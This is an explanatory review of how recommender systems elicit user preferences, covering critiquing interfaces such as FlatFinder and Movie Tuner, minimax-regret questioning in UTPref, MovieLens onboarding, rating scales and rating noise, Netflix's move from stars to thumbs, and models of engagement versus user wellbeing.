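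A weakness of example critiquing is that people react only to what they see. A shopper who asks for a cheap laptop with a long battery life may be shown only 3 kg machines. Since they all weigh the same, the shopper never thinks to ask for a lighter one.

Viappiani and colleagues therefore add suggestions, which are items that aren't the best match now but would be if the user had one more preference. Suppose the student has so far mentioned only rent. The system assumes a 50 per cent chance that they also care about each of the other three features. Homes 1 and 2 are cheaper than home 4, but both are furnished rooms. If the student cares about the type of home, they are as likely as not to favour the studio, so this feature has a 25 per cent chance of putting home 4 ahead. The same goes for furniture. Distance has only a 10 per cent chance, because the student would have to want a short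 journey and set a limit somewhere between 5 and 17 minutes. The chance that at least one of the three helps is

1 − 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.9 ≈ 0.49

Home 3 scores 0.45, home 2 scores 0.125 and the others score almost nothing, so home 4 is the best suggestion. Simpler rules do worse. Suggesting the home with the shortest journey would lead to home 6, which is expensive and furnished. Suggesting the home most different from home 1 would lead to home 5, whose advantages are all available in a cheaper home.

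The group tested this with FlatFinder, a website that listed real student housing near their university. One version showed six best matches, and the other showed three matches and three suggestions. Over a hundred people used the site in the winter of 2004 to 2005, and the analysis covers the 63 who went through several rounds of revision. Users took about three rounds with either version, but they added an average of 1.46 preferences with suggestions and 0.64 without. Because the analysis leaves out people who stopped early, it can't show whether suggestions kept anyone from giving up.

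Forty students then used both versions under supervision. Afterwards they read through all 100 flats and said which they really liked best:

| | First search | Second search |
|---|---|---|
| **Group 1** | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
| Found their favourite flat | 45% | 80% |
| Rounds | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| Preferences stated | 5.3 | 6.2 |
| **Group 2** | With suggestions | Without suggestions |
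| Found their favourite flat | 72% | 67% |
| Rounds | 4.1 | 6.3 |
| Preferences stated | 5.4 | 4.5 |

The improvement of "up to 78%" that Viappiani and colleagues report is the rise from 45 to 80 per cent in group 1. Some of that could come from practice, since the students were searching the same flats for a second time, but group 2 did not improve on its second search, which suggests that practice alone wasn't enough. The best comparison is between the two groups' first searches, before any practice, which gave 45 per cent without suggestions and 72 per cent with them. With about 20 students in each group, that gap could still be chance, but the rest of the evidence also favours suggestions. Suggestions also saved a little time, with first searches taking 7 minutes 39 seconds instead of 8 minutes 9 seconds.

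Among the students who missed their favourite in the first search, 83 per cent of those who stated more preferences in the second search found it, compared with 45 per cent of the rest. However, a statistical test did not confirm that the extra preferences explained the gain in accuracy. Viappiani and colleagues think the suggestions led students to state better preferences as well as more of them.

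In a direct comparison, users chose more accurately and with less effort when they made up their own critiques than when they used dynamic critiquing. *Interaction design guidelines on critiquing-based recommender systems*, by Chen and Pu, found that combining ready-made critiques with users' own gave users the most confidence in their decisions and made them most eager to return. Letting people critique any of several items, instead of only one, also made their choices more accurate.

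### When the best items to show are also the best question

FlatFinder gave half its screen to good matches and half to items meant to draw out information. In *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, Viappiani and Boutilier (2011) proved that, under broad conditions, a system doesn't have to give up space for good recommendations to learn about the user.

Suppose a restaurant guide can show two restaurants, and believes that 60 per cent of its users care mainly about price and 40 per cent about quiet. Their utilities are:

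| | Price-minded user | Quiet-minded user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canteen | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.66 |
| Diner | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.64 |
| Tearoom | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.48 |

The canteen and the diner have the highest averages. If the guide shows those two and each user takes the better one, the average utility is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70. The pair is much more valuable as a question, because a user who picks the diner must care about quiet. The guide can then recommend the tearoom to that user, which raises the average to 0.90. But if the guide had shown the canteen and the tearoom from the start, users would have got 0.90 immediately, and their choices would have been just as informative.

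The proof generalises this swap. Write P_x for the system's beliefs after the user picks item x from a set S. The value of S as a recommendation is the expected utility of the item the user picks, and its value as a question is the expected utility of the best item the system could recommend afterwards:

Recommendation value = Σ Pr(x) · EU(x, P_x)

Question value = Σ Pr(x) · MEU(P_x)

A set's question value is never lower than its recommendation value, because the system can always recommend the item the user picked. We can replace each item in any set with the best recommendation the system could make after the user picked it, as the tearoom replaced the diner. A user who chooses freely from the new set does at least as well as one who answers the old question and takes the system's advice, so the new set's recommendation value is at least as high as the old set's question value. The set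 with the highest recommendation value therefore also has the highest question value, and the two values are equal.

The result holds for minimax regret as well as for probabilities. It assumes that the system shows a fixed number of items, looks only one question ahead, and values a set by the best item in it, and that the user picks that item correctly. If users err at a small constant rate, the result still holds with a minor change to the size of the set. If they err more often when items are close in value, the best set to recommend is a nearly optimal question.

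This also makes good questions much faster to compute. With 506 products, an exhaustive search for the best question took two weeks. Starting from any set and repeating the swap until nothing changed took 0.05 seconds, although this method can stop at a set that isn't the best. In most simulations, the system found the user's best product after a few questions. These tests involved no real users, but researchers have tried a regret-based recommender called UTPref on students looking for housing.

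The theorem covers choices among the items on the screen, not critiques such as "cheaper". It also assumes that suggestions only reveal a shopper's existing utility function, so it leaves out cases where seeing a light laptop makes the shopper start to care about weight.

### Entree's logs and Movie Tuner

Entree recorded about 50,000 sessions in its first three years, from people looking for somewhere to eat rather than taking part in an experiment. Sessions lasted from one to 20 interactions. In a sample of 6,600 sessions, only 264, or 4 per cent, included reactions to ten or more restaurants.

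The logs don't record how many people found a restaurant. Burke counted the last restaurant in a session as a success, but acknowledged that the user might have given up in frustration. He suggested that online bookings would be more reliable evidence. The same doubt applies to his test of the value of reasons, because the restaurant the program had to identify may have been the last one the user looked at before giving up. Entree also didn't track users between visits, so the logs can't be used to tell whether anyone came back for more advice.

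Movie Tuner brought critiquing to MovieLens, a University of Minnesota film site that otherwise relies on members' star ratings. Jesse Vig designed Movie Tuner with Shilad Sen and John Riedl for his doctorate. According to the Star Tribune, a user looked up a film and adjusted the tags that described it, and the list of similar films changed to match. Someone who liked a thriller but found it too bloody could ask for something similar but less violent. In *Intelligent Tagging Interfaces*, Vig presents this as a way to broaden the dialogue between a recommender and its users.

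During a seven-week field trial, 2,531 people used Movie Tuner, many times more than took part in the laptop and housing studies. They were using a site they had joined for their own purposes. As with Entree, clicks alone can't show whether people enjoyed the films they found, so the researchers also surveyed users about their experience.

### Preferences that form during the search

Viappiani and colleagues think that people who don't know the options construct their preferences as they learn what is available, rather than starting with a fixed utility function.

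The extra preferences on FlatFinder could have existed all along or been formed during the search. A student may have always wanted a short journey but not mentioned it because every flat on the screen was equally far away. The student's utility function is then fixed, and the system has only partial information about it. A system that keeps a probability distribution can handle this, as long as it doesn't assume that students are indifferent to features they haven't mentioned. But another student may have had no opinion about furniture until an attractive unfurnished studio appeared. That student had no earlier preference for the system to find, and might have formed a different one after seeing different examples.

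The accuracy test can't separate these cases. It treats the student's choice after reading about all 100 flats as the true favourite, but reading about them may have changed what the student wanted.

Students in group 1 chose flats with an average rent of 587 francs without suggestions, then 613 francs with them. Group 2 had suggestions first and chose flats averaging 527 francs, then 477 francs without them, though this fall was not statistically significant. Viappiani and colleagues believe that group 1 settled for a high rent because they hadn't found a good flat, and were then willing to pay even more for features they discovered. If that is right, the order in which students saw the flats changed what they would pay, which shouldn't happen with a fixed utility function. However, the groups may have started with different budgets.

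Suggestions that help people notice what they want could also persuade them to want something more expensive. Viappiani and colleagues report that the average rent was 7 per cent higher with suggestions than without, and treat this as a sign of satisfaction, but a landlord might take it as a reason to choose which suggestions people see.

### Why few shops adopted critiquing

Some commercial products used critiquing. Burke reports that Entree's commercial successor, Recommender.com, supplied recommendations to online shops, and the Lausanne group's method became part of a tool for business travellers. But most online shops settled on filters and automatic recommendations.

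One reason is probably effort. *Blended Recommending* notes that searching with interactive filters typically takes much more effort than accepting a recommendation, and critiquing requires similar work. Even people looking for a home on FlatFinder added less than one preference on average when they had no suggestions to react to. Participants in the laptop trials said they would use the systems again, but they did not have to choose between critiquing and a list that required no work.

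Critiquing also used to take a lot of work to set up. Entree's designers had to encode facts such as the link between "Pacific New Wave" cooking and its Asian and French sources. Burke's method of comparing users needed a table showing how similar each critique was to every other. He thought this would be impractical for films, where someone might ask for *Die Hard* without Bruce Willis. Movie Tuner avoided much of this work by using machine learning to estimate how strongly each tag applied to each film, so the difficulty of setting up critiquing explains less about later years.

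Limited computing power is a weaker explanation. A critiquing site has to run a separate search for each user's preferences, which could overload a busy server. But by 2002 the Lausanne group had found a way to run the search on the user's own computer.

The range of suitable products may matter more. Viappiani and colleagues recommend their method for unfamiliar products at low to medium prices, and expect more thorough questioning to work better for very important decisions. People choose films and books so often that a company can learn from their past behaviour. That leaves occasional purchases such as cameras and laptops, where critiquing had to compete with ordinary search forms. In the laboratory, critiquing was almost three times as accurate as the forms and took slightly more effort. A shop might never notice this advantage, because it can't tell from a purchase whether the customer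 missed a better laptop.

### From buttons to conversation

Some early recommenders imitated a conversation. Viappiani and colleagues describe the Adaptive Place Advisor, which asked people in Palo Alto what kind of food they wanted. Users could answer, say that they didn't care, or ask what the choices were. If no restaurant met every requirement, the system asked which one they would relax. Another program, ExpertClerk, imitated a shop assistant by asking questions to narrow the range, then showing three products, one typical and two at opposite extremes. This combination was more efficient than asking or showing alone.

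With a recommender built on a language model, users can write critiques in their own words. Someone looking for a flat can say that this one is nearly right but too far from their sister, even if the interface has no button for that critique. This also removes much of the set-up work.

It is harder to judge how well such a system brings out preferences that people haven't formed or noticed yet. The 2025 work on language models in auctions and course allocation can't show this, because its simulated people had complete preferences from the start. FlatFinder's users stated more preferences because of the flats they saw, not because they had a better way to express themselves, so an assistant that shows only 3 kg laptops may still not learn that its user would like a lighter one.

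## UTPref: a regret-based recommender tested on students seeking housing

UTPref, another recommender for student housing, asks students questions about their preferences, whereas FlatFinder let them decide which preferences to mention. It picks each question to reduce its maximum regret, the most by which the home it recommends could fall short of the best one for that student. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012) describe the underlying method, which they first presented in 2007, in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*. They then tested UTPref on 40 people.

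### Values for overlapping groups of attributes

UTPref uses a generalized additive model, which adds up values for small groups of attributes, as in the earlier house example, whereas an ordinary additive model values each attribute separately. The groups may overlap.

Suppose homes differ in only three ways: whether they are near campus, near a bus stop, and have parking. Both the bus stop and the parking matter more when the home is far away, so distance belongs to two groups:

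u(home) = u₁(distance, bus) + u₂(distance, parking)

The overlap makes it harder to ask about one group of attributes at a time. Boutilier (2014), in *2534 Lecture 3*, gives the example of a car worth 10. The model could assign 6 to its colour and doors and 4 to its doors and engine power, or 9 and 1. Both splits can describe the same preferences, because value can move between the two groups through the attribute they share. The question "How much is this colour with two doors worth?" therefore has no definite answer.

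Braziunas and Boutilier solve this by fixing the neighbouring attributes at a reference level. If the reference level is "no parking", u₁ is the value of the distance and the bus stop in a home without parking, and u₂ is what parking adds at that distance. A question about buses has to include "assume there is no parking", but it can leave out every attribute that shares no group with distance or buses. This keeps questions short, which matters because people can meaningfully compare options on only about five or six attributes at a time.

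In each question about a single group, the student compares either two combinations or a combination with a gamble. A few questions about complete homes are also needed to put the groups on a common scale.

### From answers to a recommendation

Suppose a home near campus with a bus stop and parking is worth 1, and a home with none of these advantages is worth 0. Suppose also that the system has already recorded that parking adds 0.2 near campus and 0.3 far from it. A home near campus with a bus stop but no parking is then worth 0.8.

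Two numbers are still uncertain, both for homes without parking. A home near campus without a bus stop is worth 0.8w, where w is between 0.5 and 0.85. A distant home with a bus stop is worth 0.8v, where v is between 0.2 and 0.8. Three homes are available, each with one drawback:

| Home | Drawback | Value | Possible range | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No parking | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
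| B | No bus stop | 0.8w + 0.2 | 0.60 to 0.88 | 0.34 |
| C | Far from campus | 0.8v + 0.3 | 0.46 to 0.94 | 0.42 |

The system recommends A, because A can fall at most 0.14 short, which happens if C is worth 0.94.

The system chooses its question by considering only the recommended home and the rival that could beat it by the most, here A and C. A's value is known and C's depends on v, so the system asks about v. It doesn't ask about w yet, although w is also uncertain. If several numbers affected the two homes, it would ask about the one with the highest score, which is roughly the number's weight times half the width of its range. For v, the score is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24.

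The question divides the range of v in half. The system asks whether, assuming there is no parking, the student would rather live far from campus beside a bus stop or take an even chance between living near campus beside a bus stop and living far away without one. If they prefer the gamble, v is below 0.5 and C is worth at most 0.70, down 0.24 as the score predicted. A's maximum regret falls only to 0.08, because B could still be worth 0.88. If they prefer the distant home, v is at least 0.5 and A's maximum regret stays at 0.14. The system then repeats the question with a 65 per cent chance of the home near campus, and either answer brings the maximum regret down to 0.08 or less.

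The system could also ask a comparison question: if neither home has parking, does the student prefer a distant one with a bus stop to a nearby one without a bus stop? A "yes" means v ≥ w, so v is at least 0.5 and C is always better than B. The system then recommends C, with a maximum regret of 0.10. A "no" means w ≥ v, which leaves A's maximum regret at 0.14.

### Results with simulated users

Braziunas and Boutilier first tested the method on two problems, using simulated users with randomly generated preferences. One was to choose among 186 apartments described by eight attributes, which required 156 numbers. The other was the earlier rental-car problem, which now required 378 numbers.

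For cars, every strategy that included gambles cut maximum regret from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions. Comparisons within a group were very effective for about the first ten questions, but a strategy that used only these comparisons did worse overall. Only strategies that also asked about complete homes or cars reduced regret to zero. The software took about a second to update its recommendation after each answer.

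These results depend on users being able to answer whatever the program asks. In the earlier *Regret-based Utility Elicitation in Constraint-based Decision Problems*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues assumed that people would find it reasonably easy to compare an outcome with a gamble. A program can easily handle forty such questions, but students searching FlatFinder typically went through only four to six rounds.

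### What the 40 users made of it

The user study, published in 2010, tested whether the method found good homes, whether people understood and accepted minimax regret, and whether the carefully worded questions worked better than simpler ones. Boutilier (2009) summarised the results in a talk, *Preference Elicitation with Subjective Features*, while the paper was under review. People understood minimax regret and found it reasonably intuitive, though they accepted some types of question more readily than others. The system reached near-optimal choices with much less time and effort than people needed to search a small database themselves, and users were very satisfied.

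The summary gives no figures, so it doesn't show how close to optimal the "near-optimal" results were. Measuring this would also require treating some later judgement by the student as the truth, as with FlatFinder.

In the third and most surprising result, Boutilier concluded that additive models are not realistic, but that the methods needed to question people soundly about a generalized additive model are "overkill". The example suggests why. Suppose the system asks whether the student prefers a distant home with a bus stop to a nearby one without, but doesn't say "assume there is no parking". A student who imagines homes with parking will add 0.3 to the distant home and 0.2 to the nearby one, which changes their answer only if the nearby home was ahead by less than 0.1. The careful wording therefore matters only when the options are close or the groups interact strongly, and it makes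 every question longer.

A study of 40 people can't rule out a moderate benefit from the careful wording, however. If 20 people had used each version, success rates of 80 and 60 per cent would not have differed significantly. The study gives better evidence on whether people can use such a system, since widespread confusion or annoyance would have been obvious.

The task also favoured the method. Most students know what a bus stop or a parking space is worth to them, and they have no reason to mislead a program that is helping them find a home. The results are little evidence of how the method would perform with unfamiliar products, or in auctions where bidders gain by hiding their preferences. Searching a small database by hand is also a weak baseline. A larger database would make that search slower, but people would then probably use filters or critiques instead.

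Designers may also have to explain why they are asking a question. In user studies of elicitation interfaces, Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues found that people did not want to spend effort that seemed unnecessary. Participants found it helpful to explore how their interests and preferences affected which outcomes were desirable. A student who wants to live near campus may see no point in a question about distant homes, even when the answer could change the recommendation. A designer could show the student home C and explain that it might be better than home A.

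### When an answer is wrong

As in the medical example, one wrong answer can rule out the student's true utility function and make UTPref's reported maximum regret false. Asking the same question again doesn't fix this. If the second answer differs from the first, no value of v satisfies both, so no utility function remains.

A probabilistic model can cope with such a contradiction, because each answer only makes some values of v more likely than others. Since people err most when two options are close, many systems use a logistic formula instead of a fixed error rate:

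Pr(person chooses x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k · [u(x) − u(y)]))

The number k measures how reliable the person is. With k = 10, they choose the better option 73 per cent of the time when the gap is 0.1 and 98 per cent when it is 0.4. But the system can no longer guarantee a maximum loss, and the designer has to estimate k.

Neither error model corrects for systematic mistakes. *A Study in Preference Elicitation under Uncertainty*, a thesis on regret-based methods, cites strong evidence that people depart from expected utility in consistent ways, and argues that the standard questioning process can be incompatible with how they judge risks. Suppose a student treats an even chance as if it were 42 per cent, and v is 0.45. They will turn down the gamble every time, and the system will record v as at least 0.5. This weakness is awkward for a housing recommender because the student is choosing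 between known homes, and the gambles are only a way to measure value.

The reference level could cause a similar problem. Braziunas and Boutilier suggest that it can be an option the user already has, such as their present home, to make the questions easier to picture. But people tend to overvalue what they own. In an experiment that Boutilier describes to his students, people given a coffee mug wanted a median of $5.79 to sell it, while others offered a median of $2.25 to buy one. Students might therefore overvalue the features of the home they are about to leave.

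Few later studies seem to have tested regret-based questions on real users. *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space* (2026) describes a recommender for rental homes that uses probabilities instead of regret. It first estimates the user's preferences from an interview conducted by a language model, then refines the estimate with pairwise comparisons. On rental listings from two large European cities, using a compressed description of each home improved the accuracy of the final rankings by 12 per cent.

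### Letting users define "safe"

UTPref's questions use the attributes in its listings, but people often think in broader terms. One student may call a home safe if it has a secure entrance and isn't on the ground floor, while another cares about smoke alarms and a well-lit street. Boutilier and his colleagues therefore developed a method that lets users introduce such attributes themselves. It adds a bonus to the value of any item that meets the user's own definition:

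u(x) = r(x) + b · c(x)

Here r(x) is the value of the listed attributes, b is the bonus, and c(x) is 1 if the item meets the definition and 0 otherwise. The system learns the definition by asking about examples, such as "do you consider this home safe?" Each answer rules out some definitions. For instance, if the student calls a ground-floor home safe, their definition can't require an upper floor.

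The system needs to learn only enough to make a good choice. Suppose safety is worth 0.2, and three homes are worth 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 without it. The third can't be the best, because it would be worth only 0.6 even if it were safe. The second could be worth 0.8, so the system asks whether the student considers the first home safe. If they do, the first is worth 0.9 and the system can recommend it without asking more questions, although it still doesn't know what the student means by "safe".

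When both the definition and the values are uncertain, the system can split its maximum regret into a part from each and ask about whichever contributes more. The researchers tested these strategies on simulated users, with up to 30 attributes. They assumed that a definition is a list of required features and that the catalogue records all of them. If the listings don't mention street lighting, the system can't learn a definition that depends on it.

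Some attributes have no such definition. Boutilier gives the example of a "cute" car. He and his wife disagree about which cars are cute, and neither could define the word by engine size or number of doors. For these attributes he looked to collaborative filtering, which predicts one person's judgements from other people's. He was still working on the problem more than a decade later. His *Research Papers available online* lists several papers from 2022 to 2024 on "soft" and subjective attributes in recommenders, including one on discovering what such words mean to each user.

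## Ratings and behaviour on film, video and social platforms

Film sites have long used collaborative filtering, the method Boutilier turned to for "cute" cars, so they ask new users to rate some films. Each request is a query, and someone choosing a film for the evening will answer far fewer than a student choosing a home. The largest services later relied mostly on what people clicked on and watched, which takes no extra effort from users, though some have since gone back to asking users about their preferences.

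### Which films to ask about

In 2002, new members of MovieLens saw pages of ten films until they had rated at least ten. Rashid, Albert and colleagues (2002), in *Getting to Know You*, tested ways of choosing those films. A good choice divides opinion. If nearly everyone likes *Titanic*, the site learns little from one more person who likes it. Entropy measures the division:

H = −Σ p_i · log₂ p_i

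Here p_i is the share of the film's ratings that are i stars. The entropy is zero if every rating is the same, and about 2.3 bits if all five ratings are equally common.

The user must also have seen the film to rate it. In a pilot that ranked films by entropy alone, two people each had to look through several hundred films before they found ten to rate. Rashid and colleagues therefore multiplied entropy by popularity, which approximates the information the site can expect from showing a film. Suppose 60 per cent of users have seen a film with an entropy of 1.5 bits, and 2 per cent have seen one with 2.2 bits. Showing the first yields 0.9 bits on average, and the second 0.044.

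Popularity varied so much that multiplying it by entropy picked almost the same films as popularity alone. For the live test, the researchers gave entropy more influence by replacing the number of ratings with its logarithm. They also tried a personalised method. After a user rated a first film, it showed others that people who had seen that film tend to have seen too.

Over ten days, 351 people joined. Those who agreed to an experimental sign-up got one of the three new methods, and the rest got the old one, which showed mostly random films:

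| Method | New users | Gave up | Average pages, for those who finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular films | 91 | 10 | 1.9 |
| Personalised | 92 | 10 | 2.3 |
| Log popularity × entropy | 92 | 13 | 4.0 |
| Old method | 76 | 16 | 7.0 |

The method that drew most on information theory took users through twice as many pages as a list of popular films. The extra pages may have led to better recommendations, but the live test couldn't measure accuracy. The old method lost 21 per cent of its users, compared with 11 per cent for the popular list, though the old method's users had declined the experiment and may have been less patient to begin with.

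Designers can also go wrong by choosing questions because they are easy to answer. In a simulation on past ratings, the personalised method found by far the most films that people could rate, yet its predictions from 57 ratings were about as accurate as those from eight ratings of random films. Rashid and colleagues suggest this is because the method collects ratings the site could have guessed. For example, a user who rates one *Star Trek* film is asked about the others and likes those too.

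GroupLens, the laboratory that runs MovieLens, reports in its post *Onboarding New Users in Recommender Systems* that a sign-up requiring only 15 ratings took over five minutes, and that some people left before they reached the home page.

### Seconds per rating

The choice of scale also affects how much effort rating takes. In *Rating*, Sparling and Sen (2011) timed 348 people as they rated films and product reviews on four scales: a "like" button, thumbs up or down, five stars, and a slider from 0 to 100. Afterwards, participants rated how much they liked each scale, from 1 to 5.

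| Scale | Seconds per film | Seconds per review | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like button | 3.1 | 13.6 | 2.8 |
| Thumbs | 3.9 | 15.5 | 3.5 |
| Five stars | 4.1 | 16.4 | 4.2 |
| Slider | 5.1 | 17.1 | 2.6 |

Participants took 64 per cent longer to rate films with the slider than with the like button, but only 26 per cent longer to rate reviews, because they spent most of their time on a review reading it. Thumbs and stars did not differ significantly in speed. Participants clearly preferred stars, although a quarter of them had come from an advertisement on MovieLens and were presumably used to rating with stars.

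Sparling and Sen also tried to measure mental effort by timing how long people took to notice a button in the corner of the screen slowly turning red. The like button seemed to require slightly less attention than the other rating scales, and the test showed no clear difference among the others.

People gave extreme ratings more quickly than middling ones. On the five-star scale, a three-star review took about 2.5 seconds longer than a one-star review. Strong likes and dislikes often reveal the most about a person's taste, so the most informative ratings may also be the quickest to give. YouTube had found that two, three and four stars together made up only 5 per cent of its ratings, and it switched to thumbs up or down.

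### People disagree with their own ratings

Someone who rates the same film twice may give it different scores. In *Re-Evaluating the Netflix Prize*, Jasberg and Sizov (2017) asked people to rate film trailers repeatedly and used the ratings to score three simple recommenders. One recommender could rank best or worst depending on which round of ratings was used, although the people and the trailers were the same.

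Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009), in *I Like It... I Like It Not*, studied how much this noise limits a recommender's accuracy. Researchers call the limit the magic barrier. To see where it comes from, suppose a person's rating is their settled opinion m plus a random error with variance σ². If the recommender predicts π, its expected squared error is

E[(rating − π)²] = σ² + (m − π)²

If a recommender estimated every opinion exactly, only the first term would remain. Its root mean squared error (RMSE), the usual measure of accuracy for star ratings, would still be σ.

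Asking people to rate the same films twice gives an estimate of σ, the standard deviation of the error in a single rating. The difference between the two ratings contains two independent errors, so its variance is 2σ². Suppose someone rates 100 films twice, repeats 60 of the scores and changes 40 by one star. The average squared difference is 0.4, so σ² is 0.2 and the barrier, which equals σ, is about 0.45 stars.

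In a recommender with an RMSE of 0.90, noise accounts for 0.20 of the mean squared error of 0.81, and the recommender's own mistakes about people's opinions account for the other 0.61. If engineers halve the size of those mistakes, the mean squared error falls to about 0.35 and the RMSE to 0.59, an improvement of only about a third. More than half of the remaining squared error is noise that no better algorithm can remove.

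The estimate depends on the time between the two questions. People asked again the next day may remember their first answer and repeat it, which hides the noise. After a year, some will have changed their minds, and the formula will count those changes as noise too.

Noise also makes it harder to rank recommenders. The Netflix Prize was a $1 million public contest to predict members' star ratings. Jasberg and Sizov calculated a 24 per cent chance that the systems in third and fourth place would have swapped places if members had rated the films again. For any two systems from ninth to twelfth place, the chance was between 41 and 50 per cent. These figures are probably too high, because their formula treats the errors in two systems' scores as independent. All contestants were scored on the same ratings, so a careless rating would often have worsened both scores.

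One remedy for noisy ratings is to ask users to rate the same item again. *Denoising explicit feedback for recommender systems* (Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues, 2011), a patent application by the telecoms company Telefónica, describes a way to combine the two ratings. The program keeps the one nearer the middle of the scale if they are close, so a 5 followed by a 4 becomes a 4, and deletes the rating if they are far apart.

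Users won't rate everything twice, so the program has to choose which ratings to check. Re-asking about extreme ratings improved predictions more than re-asking about middling ones, even though middling ratings are the least consistent. Extreme ratings have more influence on what the program recommends, and large errors weigh heavily in the RMSE. As with the patient choosing between a drug and surgery, the most useful question wasn't about whatever was most uncertain.

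### How much information a rating carries

A finer scale lets people say more, but takes longer and may mostly record noise. Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues (2012), in *How Many Bits Per Rating*, put both effects into one number. They measured the mutual information between a person's preference and their rating, meaning the average reduction in uncertainty about one from learning the other. Nobody can observe the preference directly. But if two ratings of the same film reflect the same preference and have independent errors, then

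I(rating 1; rating 2) ≤ I(rating; preference)

The information that the first rating carries about the second is therefore a lower bound on what either carries about the preference.

Ratings from an earlier MovieLens experiment carried an estimated 0.42 bits each on a two-point scale, 0.83 on a six-point scale and 0.81 on a ten-point scale. Offering more than six choices therefore added no information in this data. A two-point rating could carry a full bit if people never changed their answers. The estimate of 0.42 is what one would expect if people liked half the films they saw and changed about 14 per cent of their answers when asked again.

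Kluver and colleagues then divided the information in each rating by the time it takes, using Sparling and Sen's measurements. The two-point scale yielded 0.11 bits per second and the ten-point scale 0.19. These figures combine two separate experiments, and nobody had yet compared the scales directly. On this evidence, though, thumbs are a poor choice for a user who is willing to rate, because they save little time and lose about half the information.

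### Netflix gives up its stars

Netflix replaced stars with thumbs in 2017. In a 2016 test on hundreds of thousands of members, thumbs attracted three times as many ratings as stars. If the estimates by Kluver and colleagues carried over, three thumbs ratings would provide 1.27 bits of information, compared with 0.81 from one ten-point rating, so Netflix would have gained information overall. This comparison is rough because Netflix used a different scale and the extra ratings may have come from people who cared less about accuracy.

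Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* attributes the threefold increase to what members thought their ratings were for. Many thought that stars contributed to a public average, as on a shopping site, but understood that thumbs would shape their own suggestions. Some of the increase may also have been due to novelty. The time saved can hardly explain so large an increase, because a thumb took only about a fifth of a second less than a star in the experiment.

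By then, ratings of any kind mattered less to Netflix. Variety reported in March 2017 that the company had at one point held over 10 billion star ratings, and that more than half of its members had rated more than 50 titles. Todd Yellin, its head of product, told journalists that these ratings matched behaviour poorly. Members gave documentaries five stars and silly films three, but watched the silly films more often.

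In *The Netflix Recommender System*, Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), both Netflix executives, explain that when the company sent DVDs by post, a star rating was its main evidence that a member had watched a film at all. Streaming let Netflix record what each member watched, when, on which device and for how long, and which suggestions they ignored. By 2015 it had more than 65 million members, who streamed over 100 million hours a day.

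Members also left little time for questions. A typical member lost interest after 60 to 90 seconds of browsing, having considered 10 to 20 titles. The 15-rating sign-up at MovieLens would have taken several times that long.

Music services needed ratings even less. *Implicit data and collaborative filtering* (2013), a post about the approach at Spotify, describes a table that records how many times each user has played each track. Every entry in this table is known, including the zeros, whereas a table of star ratings is mostly blank. But a zero is ambiguous, much like a missing bid in a spectrum auction, because the listener may have avoided the track or never heard of it.

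### Viewing time as a measure of value

Behavioural data also suited Netflix's subscription business. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt argue that a subscription company whose customers can cancel at any time maximises its revenue by doing roughly what is best for them. They estimate that recommendations and personalisation saved Netflix more than $1 billion a year, largely by keeping members from cancelling.

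However, cancellations are a slow and insensitive measure. If half the members in a test stayed subscribed, Netflix needed about two million people in each group to detect a difference of 0.1 percentage points. It therefore also measured viewing time, which correlated strongly with whether members stayed. Netflix usually ran a test for two to six months and preferred the version that improved these measures.

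Gomez-Uribe and Hunt trust test results over people's opinions, including their own. They show two lists of programmes similar to *House of Cards*. People tend to think the second is better, partly because it includes the original British series, but the first did better in a test. Customers also ask for as much choice as possible, but a few well-chosen suggestions work better in practice.

Viewing time has its own distortions, some of which the two executives acknowledge. Counting hours weights a 60-episode series far more heavily than a film, while counting distinct titles favours films too much. Many tests also increased viewing without measurably affecting cancellations. The correlation between viewing and staying subscribed doesn't establish that each additional hour benefited the member.

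Readers who commented on Variety's report raised a similar objection to Yellin's example. One said they often left undemanding programmes on in the background, but watched a good film only once, with their full attention. Others had used their stars as a diary of what they had seen. These commenters are hardly typical subscribers, but for anyone who watches as the first reader does, hours measure how often a programme suits the moment, which is different from what stars measure.

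### When people watch more than they want to

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a platform that aims to make its users better off but observes only their engagement, meaning what they click on and how long they stay. The modelled users have inconsistent preferences, so impulse can keep a person watching when, on reflection, they would prefer to stop.

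A simplified example shows how this can mislead the platform. Suppose Ana opens a video app to see a clip from a friend, which is worth 5 to her. After each video, she gets drawn into another with probability p, whatever she had planned. Each extra video leaves her worse off by 1, because she would rather be asleep. She watches 1/(1 − p) videos on average, and she opens the app only if she expects the whole session to be worth more than zero.

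| Chance of being hooked | Videos per session | Value to Ana | Does she open the app? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 10 | −4 | No |

As the platform makes its videos harder to resist, Ana watches more but gains less. Her viewing peaks at about six videos, when the session is worth nothing to her, and beyond that point she deletes the app. Kleinberg and colleagues' model produces both long sessions of little value and a steady rise in engagement that ends with the user quitting "cold turkey".

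If the extra videos were each worth 1 to her instead of −1, a session of five videos would be worth 9 and a session of ten 14. The platform would see the same rise from five to ten, but she would be better off. Whether more engagement helps or harms people depends on how the content changed, and viewing figures alone don't show that.

This weakens the argument from subscriptions. Ana still comes back at p = 0.8, when the app has lost three quarters of its value to her, so a company watching for cancellations would notice nothing until she left. Netflix's members have a reason to reconsider each month when they pay, which users of a free service funded by advertising don't have.

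The model does not show how common Ana's situation is. It also assumes that the considered preference is the one that counts, which people may reasonably dispute. A man who gives a documentary five stars and then watches a comedy may have given in to impulse, or he may have rated the documentary highly because he thinks he ought to like it.

### Twitter's ranking and what its users said they wanted

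Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the two kinds of evidence on Twitter. They asked users about tweets chosen by its engagement-based algorithm and tweets from a feed that showed the newest first. They preregistered the study, which limits the scope for picking favourable results afterwards.

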